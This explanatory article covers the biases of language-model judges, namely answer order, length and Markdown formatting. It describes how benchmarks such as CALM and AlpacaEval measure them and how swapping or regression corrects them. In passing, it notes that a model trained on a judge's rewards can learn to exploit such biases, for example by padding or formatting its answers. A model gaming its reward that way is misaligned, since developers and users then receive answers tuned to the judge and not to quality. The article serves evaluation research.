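# Language-model judge biases that act as unwritten grading criteria

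## How a language-model judge grades, and how a bias in it is measured

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, prompted to grade answers instead of writing them. It mostly grades other models' answers. Researchers began using these judges because open-ended requests, such as one for a travel blog post about Hawaii, have no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive. The judge works from a guideline, a set of written instructions that usually lists several grading criteria, such as accuracy or completeness.

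Verdicts also shift with features that have little to do with those criteria, such as the order of the answers, their length, and whether they use bullet points or cite a book. A cue is a feature like these that should make no difference under the guideline. A cue that systematically shifts verdicts acts as an unwritten criterion.

### What goes in and what comes out

Many later studies take their judge prompt from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions for chatbots. For each question, the judge compares two answers, a format called pairwise comparison. The prompt contains a guideline, the question and the two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. Under the guideline, the judge decides which assistant follows the user's instructions and answers the question better, considering six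 factors: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge writes a short explanation, then a code for A, B or a tie.

In direct scoring, the judge sees one answer and scores it, from 1 to 10 in MT-Bench. Scoring takes fewer judgments than pairwise comparison when there are many models, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But scores can miss a small difference between two answers, and they probably shift more than pairwise verdicts do when the judge changes. Either format can include a reference solution, which helps a good deal in mathematics. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

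Rubric marking splits the guideline into separate criteria and has the judge mark each one. In *RubricArmor* (2026) the judge returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail on every criterion, and the answer's score is simply the share of criteria it passes. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses the same yes-or-no marks but gives each criterion a weight in advance:

score = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … ), where a is the mark (0 or 1) and w the weight of each criterion.

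In a rubric of this kind, a formula sets how much each criterion counts. The MT-Bench prompt lists six factors without weights, so the judge has to decide how much each one matters. Cues can still affect a score computed by formula, through the marks on individual criteria. For example, a judge might pass a neatly laid-out answer on "completeness" when it would have failed a plain one.

Developers use these verdicts mainly in benchmarks and in training. A benchmark's ranking of chatbots can depend on a judge's verdicts, and Zheng and colleagues defended this practice by showing that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and training uses each answer's score as a reward, making high-scoring answers more likely. *Autorubric* (2026) used a judge's rubric scores as the reward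 on a set of 402 prompts, with about seven expert-written criteria per prompt, and paid about $12 for the judging over 50 training steps. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, although the companies document the practice only in part. A biased judge distorts a benchmark's ranking, but it can do more harm in training, because the model learns to produce whatever earns a high score, including qualities that the written criteria don't mention.

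### Silent, unweighted, forbidden

A grading guideline can leave a cue out, list it as a criterion, or forbid the judge from using it, and the MT-Bench prompt has examples of each. It doesn't mention citations, emotional tone or headings. It lists level of detail as a criterion, without assigning it a weight. It forbids the judge from letting the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants influence its grading.

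Whether a preference counts as a fault depends on the judge's instructions. A judge that prefers answers with citations breaks no instruction in this prompt, and one could argue that a source makes an answer more helpful. The preference is clearly a fault only if the citation is worthless, which is why experimenters tend to use invented ones. For level of detail, the only possible dispute is over how much it should count. The prompt doesn't specify how much extra detail makes up for one factual error, so a single verdict can hardly violate it. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *JudgeProfile* about rubrics in a judge's prompt, which name criteria but leave the judge to weigh them and resolve conflicts between them. If the prompt forbids the use of a cue, any systematic effect of that cue is a failure to follow the instructions.

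The boundaries are unclear in practice. Under the pairwise prompt, the judge is supposed to consider detail but not length, yet detailed answers tend to be long. The MT-Bench prompt for scoring a single answer lists the same six factors but doesn't mention length, so a judge that favors long answers violates the pairwise prompt but not this one.

### A toy model of a verdict

It helps to have a picture of how criteria and cues might combine. The one below is an illustration with invented weights. Suppose the chance that a judge prefers answer A depends on a sum z:

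P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = (weighted differences between A and B on the criteria) + (weighted differences between A and B on the cues)

The first line is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A z of 0 gives 50%, large positive values give probabilities near 100%, and large negative values give probabilities near 0%. In this example, accuracy is the only criterion, with a weight of 2 for each factual error, and formatting is the only cue, with a weight of 0.8. Answer A has headings and bullet points, while answer B is plain prose.

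If the two answers contain the same number of errors, accuracy contributes nothing to z, so z is 0.8 and the judge picks the formatted answer 69% of the time. This is tie-breaking, where a cue affects which answer the judge picks when both are equal on the written criteria.

If the formatted answer has one more error than the plain one, z is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 and the formatted answer wins 23% of the time. Without the formatting, z would be −2 and it would win 12% of the time. So in about 11 comparisons out of 100, the less accurate answer wins because of its formatting. Each of these is an override, in which a cue reverses a verdict that the written criteria settle. The more accurate answer still usually wins, because 0.8 is less than 2. The less accurate answer would win more often than not only if it had a cue with a weight above 2, or several smaller cues whose weights add up to more than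 2. Three cues of 0.8 each add up to 2.4, and then the answer with the extra error wins 60% of the time.

Tie-breaking is the milder of the two, because a judge needs some basis for choosing between tied responses, particularly when the prompt doesn't let it declare a tie. In an override, the judge follows the bias instead of the guideline.

Real judges roughly fit this picture. Cao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, collected verdicts from 21 judges on 50,013 pairs of answers. They also had each judge compare the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity or correctness, and then fitted a logistic function of the weighted attribute differences to the judge's overall choices. The fitted functions predicted about 82% of the choices, so the toy model is only an approximation. Each judge's weights were nearly the same on different halves of the data (reliability of 0.91 to 0.99), but they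 differed a lot between judges (average correlation of 0.61). The paper notes that the weights describe a judge's behavior, not its internal computation. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, applies the same kind of regression to people, adding terms for length and formatting to a logistic model of human votes between anonymous chatbots.

By this arithmetic, the same formatting weight shifts 19 verdicts in 100 when the answers are equal, 11 when they differ by one error, and 2 when they differ by two. The measured size of a bias therefore depends on how close in quality the test answers are, even if the judge stays the same.

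### Ways to catch a cue at work

The simplest method is to show the judge the same pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. A judge that chooses the first answer both times is choosing by position, and the experimenter can detect this without knowing which answer is better. Zheng and colleagues made their test deliberately hard by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs so similar that humans could not always tell them apart.

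Experimenters test most other cues by adding them to one of the two answers. The judge grades the pair with and without the cue, such as a citation, and the experimenters count how many verdicts change. This method is the most flexible but also the easiest to get wrong, because an edit meant to add only length or only emotion may also make the answer less clear.

A cleaner variant shows the judge the same content presented in two ways. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) presents a correct answer once as plain text and once behind a Markdown bullet (Markdown is markup that produces lists and bold type), and asks the judge which version is more faithful. The two are equally faithful, so a consistent preference must come from the presentation. However, the test keeps the versions in a fixed order, so a preference for one position can be mistaken for a preference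 for bullets. Such pairs can also only reveal how a judge breaks ties. Testing whether a bias can outweigh correctness requires answers known to be true or false. The same paper also pairs a factual answer with a hallucinated one, meaning one that a model made up. An experimenter could attach a cue to the false answer in such a pair and count how often it wins.

All of these counts need a baseline, because a judge's verdict can change when the same comparison is run again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that 14% of pairwise verdicts changed on a rerun, so a cue that appears to flip 14 verdicts in 100 may have had no effect. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), an audit of judges that grade edited images, treats an effect as distinguishable from noise only when it exceeds both the change after a plain repetition and the change after a sham alteration. A highly repeatable judge can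 still be biased. Of the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), two scored above 0.95 for repeatability, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and still had a severe bias towards one position.

### CALM and its rerun

The most complete worked example of this method is CALM, a benchmark from Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*. It covers twelve biases and tested six judges, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Each item starts as an ordinary pairwise prompt in which one answer counts as the better. CALM then alters one thing. Either another language model rewrites an answer, or a template changes the prompt around it, and an unbiased judge should give the same verdict as before. (Two of the twelve biases use direct scoring instead.)

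One set of items contains math and science questions with definite solutions. For example, one item asks for the price of a pen that costs a dollar less than a magazine. GPT-4-Turbo wrote both answers, and both arrive at $1, but the better one explains the steps plainly while the worse one rambles ("boom, you got the mag price"). The other set has 439 questions from public preference datasets, and the answer each dataset lists as preferred is labeled "better."

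In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (October 2026) repeated nine of the twelve tests and added three of their own. They mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. For comparison, they sent the same prompts to seven language-model judges. Two of these, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, date from CALM's time. The other five are from 2026: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The judges' instruction is almost word for word the one from MT-Bench, without the option of a tie. It therefore forbids judges from using three of the tested cues and doesn't mention most of the others.

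| Test | What changes in the prompt | Which answer carries the cue | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | the answers swap places | both move | forbids it |
| Verbosity | redundant phrases pad an answer | the worse; the better in an added test | forbids it |
| Compassion fade | model names replace "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" | the worse gets the more famous name | forbids it |
| Authority | an invented book, web address or quotation | the worse; the better in an added test | silent |
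| Sentiment | a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone | each in turn | silent |
| Bandwagon | a claim that 60 to 90% of people prefer one answer | the worse | silent |
| Distraction | a remark on what one assistant likes to eat | each in turn | silent |
| Diversity | a note on one assistant's identity, such as "refugee" | each in turn | silent |
| Neutral note (added) | the same note with "software engineer" | each in turn | silent |
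| Fallacy oversight | nonsense replaces the reasoning, the result stays | the better | names accuracy, so the verdict should change |

An alteration can be as small as one added sentence. In one bandwagon item, the question is "How far are you from Paris?" The better answer explains that an AI has no physical location, and the worse one expresses uncertainty about the distance. The altered prompt ends with a new sentence claiming that 90% of people believe the worse answer is better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not change its verdict, and its explanation noted that popularity is not a measure of accuracy.

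CALM's released items always show the better answer first, so a judge that favors the first answer would look accurate. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also shuffled the order so that the better answer comes first in half of the items. Each judge then received 972 original prompts twice and 13,251 altered prompts once.

CALM's main measure is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the alteration. Next to it stands the consistency rate, the share that stay the same when the judge gets the unaltered prompt a second time. Ye and colleagues reported the two side by side. The rerun subtracts one from the other:

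excess = (1 − robustness rate) − (1 − consistency rate) = consistency rate − robustness rate

Suppose a judge changes 12 verdicts in 100 when a cue is added, and 4 in 100 when the same prompt is sent again. The excess is 12 − 4 = 8. The neutral note about a software engineer shows why the subtraction matters. With the note added, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3.8-27B both changed about 8 verdicts in 100, so their robustness rates are the same. But when the prompt was repeated without the note, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 4 and Qwen changed 9. The excess is 4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and −1 for Qwen, so Qwen's apparent reaction to the note was noise.

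The excess underestimates the cue's effect. Suppose chance alone flips 10 verdicts in 100 and a cue flips 20. If the two act independently, chance will reverse 2 of the cue's 20 flips and flip 8 of the other 80 verdicts. The experimenter sees 18 + 8 = 26 changes, subtracts the 10 expected from chance and gets 16, a bit less than the true 20. The shortfall is around 18% for the least consistent judges in the rerun and small for most judges.

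In the rerun, an excess counts as a bias only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 5 changed verdicts in 100. Statistical significance is a poor guide, because even a handful of changes is significant when a judge is very repeatable. Among the typed decision models, 81 of 88 combinations of model and test were significant. Under the claimed majority, GPT-3.5 Turbo has an excess of 15 with an interval from 11 to 18, which counts as a bias. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has an excess of 6 with an interval from 4 to 9, which doesn't. The threshold of 5 is, by the paper's own account, a judgment call. With it, the median judge of 2026 is biased in four of the twelve tests, compared with six if the threshold is 2 and three if it is 10.

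The excess does not distinguish flips that break a tie from flips that override a real difference in quality. Both answers in the mathematics and science set are correct, so a flipped verdict there means that the cue outweighed clarity and coherence, not accuracy. In the preference set, some rejected answers may be as good as the preferred ones, so a flip may only break a tie. Some evidence suggests that many flips are tie-breaks. Ye and colleagues found larger effects in the preference set and suggested that its answers are closer in quality. Results from the typed decision models also support this, because their probabilities measure how sure they were before the cue was added. A cue reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9. These figures exclude emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which flipped even confident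 verdicts.

### Why the better answer needs the cue too

CALM adds padding only to the worse answer. This can reveal a bias toward long answers, because the padding may draw the judge away from the better answer, but it can hide the harm when a judge penalizes padding. In the toy model, the better answer wins 88% of the time when the other answer has an extra error. If padding has a weight of −0.8, adding it to the worse answer raises that rate to 94%, so the judge seems to have improved. Adding it to the better answer lowers the rate to 77%, which shows the harm, although the bias is equally strong in both cases. For a judge that favors padding by the same amount, the two figures are swapped.

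In the rerun, the five judges of 2026 had an excess of only 0 to 3 when the worse answer was padded, so they would have passed CALM's original test as free of length bias. But all five showed a bias when the padding was on the better answer, with an excess of 10 to 19.

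## The order in which answers are shown

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the order. It is the best-known bias of language-model judges and probably the easiest to measure, since swapping the two answers in a pairwise comparison tests whether their order affects the judgment. The MT-Bench prompt includes an instruction against this bias.

### The first measurements

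Zheng and colleagues ran the swap test on pairs of similar GPT-3.5 answers, one pair for each of the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, for 24%. In most of the other cases, the judge favored whichever answer came first.

The first answer also carries the label "Assistant A", so a judge might be reacting to the name instead of the place. To separate the two, the experimenters changed the assistants' names in the prompt and ran the test again. (The rows don't add up to 100% because some replies had the wrong format.)

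| Judge | Names | Same verdict in both orders | Favors the first answer | Favors the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | usual | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | changed | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | usual | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | changed | 51.2% | 38.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4 | usual | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | changed | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% |

Claude-v1 lost most of its preference for the first answer when the assistants' names changed, so much of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's preference hardly changed, which suggests that it came from the answer's position.

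A judge's written explanation doesn't reveal that the order of the answers affected the verdict. When GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, it preferred whichever came first, each time calling it "more detailed". It praised one answer's advice on dress code and language when that answer came first, and the other's advice on titles and eye contact when the order was reversed. The prompt lists level of detail as a criterion, so either explanation, read alone, looks like a proper use of the guideline.

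*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that order could decide which chatbot won a benchmark. The study compared Vicuna-13B, a small open model, with ChatGPT on 80 questions. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 82.5% when they came second. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna won 51% when its answers came first and 24% when they came second.

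The two studies found biases in opposite directions. ChatGPT favored the second answer in Wang and colleagues' test, while GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, favored the first in the MT-Bench test. Wang and colleagues' prompt asked for the scores before the explanation, and the MT-Bench prompt asks for the explanation first. The answers being judged also differed, so it's unclear what reversed the preference.

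### Why close pairs flip

Order matters much less when one answer is clearly better. Wang and colleagues also compared Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, a weaker model. Swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on only 4 of those 80 pairs, compared with 37 of 80 for Vicuna and ChatGPT. Its verdicts were unstable when its scores for the two answers were at most one point apart, and fairly stable when they were three or more apart.

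Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale, with 15 judges, 22 tasks, answers from about 40 models and more than 150,000 verdicts. They measured how often verdicts changed when they repeated the same prompt and when they swapped the answers, and concluded that chance does not explain position bias. The bias varied a lot between judges and tasks. It depended strongly on the quality gap between the answers and only weakly on the length of the material in the prompt.

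To see why the gap matters, suppose a judge scores answers A and B on the criteria, adds a fixed bonus b to the one shown first, and picks the higher total. Let d be A's score minus B's before the bonus.

- If A comes first, its lead is d + b.
- If A comes second, its lead is d − b.

The verdict changes with the order exactly when d lies between −b and b. With a bonus b of 0.8 and a true lead d of 0.5, A wins by 1.3 from first place and loses by 0.3 from second. A is better on the criteria, so the bonus overrides a real difference rather than breaking a tie, though the difference is small. The share of pairs that flip in an experiment is therefore the share whose gap is smaller than the bonus.

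The effect of order depends on the gap in quality that the judge can detect. *Reliability without Validity* compared how often judges changed their verdicts when the answers were swapped on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder pairs whose labels mark which answer is objectively correct. The median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, while the rate for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most accurate judges on JudgeBench, fell from 4% to 2%. If a judge can't tell which answer is correct, the order can determine its verdict. Each reversal on JudgeBench means that the judge chose the wrong answer in one of the two orders.

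### Judges of 2026

The same paper gives the broadest picture of recent judges, with about 541,000 verdicts collected in March and April 2026 from 21 judges across nine providers. Each pair of answers was shown in both orders. The position-bias score is the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins that went to the answer shown first, so 0 means that neither position has an advantage. Scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Seven of the ten judges that the paper classes as frontier-generation scored below 0.05, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094, so a recent and capable model doesn't always have a low score. The experiments used a single prompt template and switched off or limited the models' hidden reasoning, and the scores might be different with reasoning on.

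Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had high repeatability (0.992 and 0.988) but severe position bias (0.192 and 0.125). A judge that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly. The bias score can also mislead, because verdicts that flip toward the first answer shown and verdicts that flip toward the second cancel out in the average. MiniMax M2.7 scored only 0.020, but 18% of its verdicts on MT-Bench changed with the order. Some of those changes were due to chance.

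Lukassen and colleagues measured how many more verdicts changed than would be expected by chance. The excess was 37 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two judges from 2024. For the five judges from 2026, it was between 1 and 6, and none of them counts as biased under the paper's threshold. All seven judges received the same prompts, so this is a real improvement.

All eight typed decision models still count as biased by answer order, with excesses ranging from 8 for Jev and Perplexity Decider to 24 for Tev1. Perplexity Decider and Clef are both built on Qwen3.8-27B, which had an excess of 6 as an ordinary judge. Perplexity Decider's excess was 8 and Clef's was 14. The experiment can't separate the possible causes of these differences, which include the extra training, the different form of the request and the lack of a written explanation.

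Order can still matter a great deal when the answers are nearly interchangeable. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 science articles from the Guardian at about the same length. Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) then had to choose between two summaries, without the option of a tie. Their choice changed when the order was reversed in 24% to 53% of the pairs. These rates are compatible with the low figures above, because these judges are older, the summaries were close to paraphrases of each other, and the percentages include changes that happened by chance.

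### Asking in both orders

The standard remedy uses the swap test on every pair:

1. Show the judge answer A first and answer B second, and record the verdict.
2. Send a separate request with B first and A second.
3. Translate both verdicts from places back into answers, so that "the first one" in the second request means B.
4. If both verdicts name the same answer, that answer wins. If not, record a tie.

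*Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) follows this procedure to compare two chatbots, and also records a tie when only one of the two requests results in a tie. Its 500 test items required 1,000 calls to the judge. Zheng and colleagues describe a version that needs half as many calls because it asks once per pair, in a random order. Over a large benchmark the advantage of being shown first should even out, but any single verdict can still be wrong.

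If the judge returns scores or probabilities, the experimenter can average them instead of calling a tie. In the arithmetic above, A's lead is d + b in one order and d − b in the other, so the mean is d. Averaging cancels a fixed bonus and preserves even a small lead, while the tie rule discards any lead smaller than b. A real judge's bonus varies, so the cancellation is only approximate. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) uses a more cautious formula, which takes the lower of the two probabilities that each option received and rescales the results to add up to 1. An answer then needs a high probability in both orders to score well.

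Asking twice doubles the cost, but some alternatives are more expensive. Adding three worked examples to the MT-Bench prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive. Checking consistency with human experts costs much more. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates that it would take about $82,000 and 100 days for 650 questions with six answers each.

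Averaging judgments from both orders improves accuracy only slightly. Wang and colleagues tested this with six judgments per pair. GPT-4 matched the majority of three human raters on 60.9% of the questions when all six judgments used one order, and on 62.5% when three used each order. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. Among the typed decision models, averaging the two orders changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, and only the largest gain was clearly different from zero.

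The small gain is unsurprising, because asking again with the order swapped gives the judge no new information about the answers. When the two verdicts contradict each other, the experimenter's rule records a tie, even though the judge never found the answers equal. A judge that always picks the first answer would produce a tie on every pair, so the results would show no position bias, but the judge would still be useless. A high number of such ties is worth reporting because it shows how often the judge had no stable preference.

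Zarei and colleagues tried to change how judges reach a verdict by letting them answer "Equal" and having them reflect on the answers criterion by criterion before deciding. Together, these changes cut disagreement between verdicts in the two orders by 44% to 65%. The experiment measured only whether the judges agreed with themselves, so it can't show whether the remaining verdicts were better.

### In what sense order is a criterion

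For some judges, position bias fits the definition of an unwritten criterion well, because it amounts to a short rule that could appear in a grading guideline, such as "prefer the first text." *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) had six models compare texts in both orders, using 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they are to understand and 200 student essays with human grades. In both collections, when Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, changed its verdict with the order, it almost always chose whichever text came first.

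No such rule holds for other judges. When swapping the order changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the model favored the first text in 97% of cases among the school texts and in 3% among the essays. In the experiment with news summaries, judges usually favored the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly favored the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when the article came after them. Perplexity Decider's verdicts changed with the order, but it favored neither position overall.

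Order also differs from cues such as length and citations because it isn't a feature of the answer, so a model can't learn to control it during training. If the order is random, position bias makes the reward noisier without teaching the model any particular habit. But if an experimenter always shows the same system's answer first, the bias gives one system a systematic advantage.

The evidence suggests that judges fall back on order when two answers are hard to separate, rather than valuing a position for its own sake. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, judges that saw two identical answers always declared a tie, although a fixed bonus for first place should have made the first copy win. This is weak evidence, because identical texts are easy to recognize. Lukassen and colleagues cite an earlier test of Jev in which swapping the answers reversed 46% of the verdicts that Jev had given with a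 probability below 0.6, but only 3 of 1,293 verdicts at 0.9 or above. A result on news summaries fits less well, because the pairs on which judges reversed their verdicts were hardly more similar than the rest, with an average similarity of 0.876 compared with 0.868. Similar wording, at least, doesn't predict which pairs a judge will find hard to separate.

How much this matters depends on how the verdicts are used. Brocai and Becker argue that it often matters little for a ranking, because most flips involve texts that are close in rank. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict after a swap on only 22% of the pairs of school texts, and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%. Yet their rankings matched the teachers' ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Consistency on pairs far apart in quality predicted a judge's ranking accuracy much better than overall consistency did. A ranking can average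 over many comparisons, but as Lukassen and colleagues point out, every flip matters when a single verdict decides whether an answer passes a filter or earns a reward in training.

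## Length and formatting when the content is the same

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favor or penalize an answer for its length, regardless of its content. Formatting bias is a tendency to favor headings, lists and bold type over plain prose with the same content. The model being judged controls the length and formatting of its answers, though not the order in which the judge sees them, so it can learn to exploit either bias.

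Length and formatting biases are harder to measure than position bias. Experimenters can test for position bias by swapping two answers without changing their text, but a longer answer usually says more, and headings can make an answer easier to use. Experimenters therefore try to change the length or layout while keeping the content fixed, and much of the disagreement between their results comes from how well they do this.

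### The padded list

Zheng and colleagues ran the first well-known test. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on 2.

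The test detects only a preference for the longer version. A judge passes if it rates the two versions equally, and it also passes if it marks down the repetition. GPT-4's good result therefore doesn't show that length had no effect on its judgments. This limitation hardly mattered in 2023, because the concern then was that judges rewarded long answers.

### Taking length out of a win rate

A padded list can reveal a bias, but people who run benchmarks also need to know how much the bias distorts the ranking. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression to estimate this. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge compares a model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model. The model's score is its win rate, the percentage of comparisons it wins.

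The regression gives the chance that the judge prefers the model's answer. It has the same logistic form as the toy model of a verdict, with a different sum z:

z = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

- θ_m − θ_b is the difference in general quality between the model m and the baseline b.
- ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's answer, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts follow length.
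- γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψ_m − ψ_b captures the fact that one model may cope better with hard instructions than the other.

Because tanh flattens out, each further increase in length adds less to the value. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets 0.76, and no answer can get more than 1. The fit estimates φ from the verdicts. If a model wins more often on the instructions where its answer is longer, φ is positive.

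To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, use the two remaining terms to compute the probability of a win on each instruction, and average those probabilities. The result estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is somewhat worse than the baseline (θ_m − θ_b = −0.4), φ is 1, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer. Leaving difficulty aside, z is −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, and the model wins 59% of its comparisons. Removing the length term lowers z to −0.4 and the win rate to 40%, so the model now loses to the baseline.

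When Dubois and colleagues told AlpacaEval's baseline model to answer concisely or at length, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Controlling for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and the ranking by human votes in Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the judge had given length more weight than people do.

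The method's weakness is that its regression has only one length term. If a model's answers are longer on some instructions because they are more complete, φ captures part of that advantage, and the correction removes it along with the bias. The term also treats useful detail and padding alike. A judge that rewarded detail and punished padding could have a φ near zero even though it reacts strongly to both.

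### Pairs that should end in a tie

Constructed pairs avoid this problem in principle. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) wrote pairs for which the right verdict is a tie and counted how often judges picked a winner. Shi and colleagues have a different paper with the same title. Soumik's runs, from April to June 2025, used five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. The basic prompt required a verdict of A, B or tie with a reason, and didn't mention length or formatting.

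The bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer with the cue minus the share for the other answer. If a judge picks the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs, picks the shorter one in 10 and calls the rest ties, its score is (30 − 10) / 50 = +0.40. The score runs from −1 to +1, and a judge that always declares a tie gets 0.

The pairs cover 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both versions of each answer. To test length, it expanded an answer of about 64 words to about 178 without adding facts. To test formatting, it wrote the same content once in Markdown and once as plain prose. Each judge saw these pairs in both orders. In a further 25 pairs, a full answer of about 485 words was paired with a copy that Soumik had cut to about 40% of that length. The longer answer in these 25 pairs is more complete, so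 the judge should prefer it.

| Judge | Longer answer, same facts | Picked the complete answer over the cut one | Markdown over prose | Chose Markdown in a 30-pair sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 | 53% |
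| Two people | | | | 57% |

Three judges favored the longer answer, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter one. All five preferred the complete answer to the cut one, which shows that Claude and GPT-4o don't simply favor short answers. This result is less informative about the other three, because a judge that favored length regardless of content would also have chosen the complete answer.

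The length scores are less reliable than they look because they come from only 50 pairs. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts. A judge that chose at random would score at least that far from zero about half the time, at least 0.24 from zero about one time in eight, and at least 0.40 from zero less than one time in a hundred. Ties would make such chance scores rarer. So the preferences of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama are probably real, Gemini 2.5 Flash's is likely real, and Claude's could easily be chance.

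These pairs have two further problems. In 16 of the 50, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so in those 16 the longer answer was not the padded one. The longer answer also came first in 34 pairs and second in 16, and each pair was judged in only one order, unlike the formatting pairs. A judge that always chose the first answer would score (34 − 16) / 50 = +0.36, even if length had no effect on its choices. None of the five judges favored the first answer that strongly. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first answer 212 times and the second 171 times. Order may explain part of the positive scores but is unlikely to explain all of them.

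The scores also depend on the prompt: GPT-4o's rose from −0.04 to +0.26 when the prompt asked for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict.

### Markdown, and what two people made of it

The formatting scores are larger and more reliable. Each is based on 100 verdicts, and showing each pair in both orders cancels any preference for a position. Four of the five judges clearly favored Markdown.

GPT-4o's +0.10 averages opposite preferences on different topics. It favored Markdown for factual questions (+0.40) and prose for creative writing (−0.45). The other judges varied by topic too. Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions and had no preference for creative writing. Each figure comes from only 20 verdicts, but the pattern makes sense, because a numbered derivation is easier to follow than the same steps in a paragraph, and bullet points usually make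 a story worse. Soumik concedes that for technical answers the judges may be responding to a real advantage in readability.

To test whether readers share the preference, two people, including Soumik, went through 30 of the pairs in random order and chose the version they would rather read and use. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges with a strong preference chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people agreed on 53% of the pairs, barely above the 50% expected from random choices.

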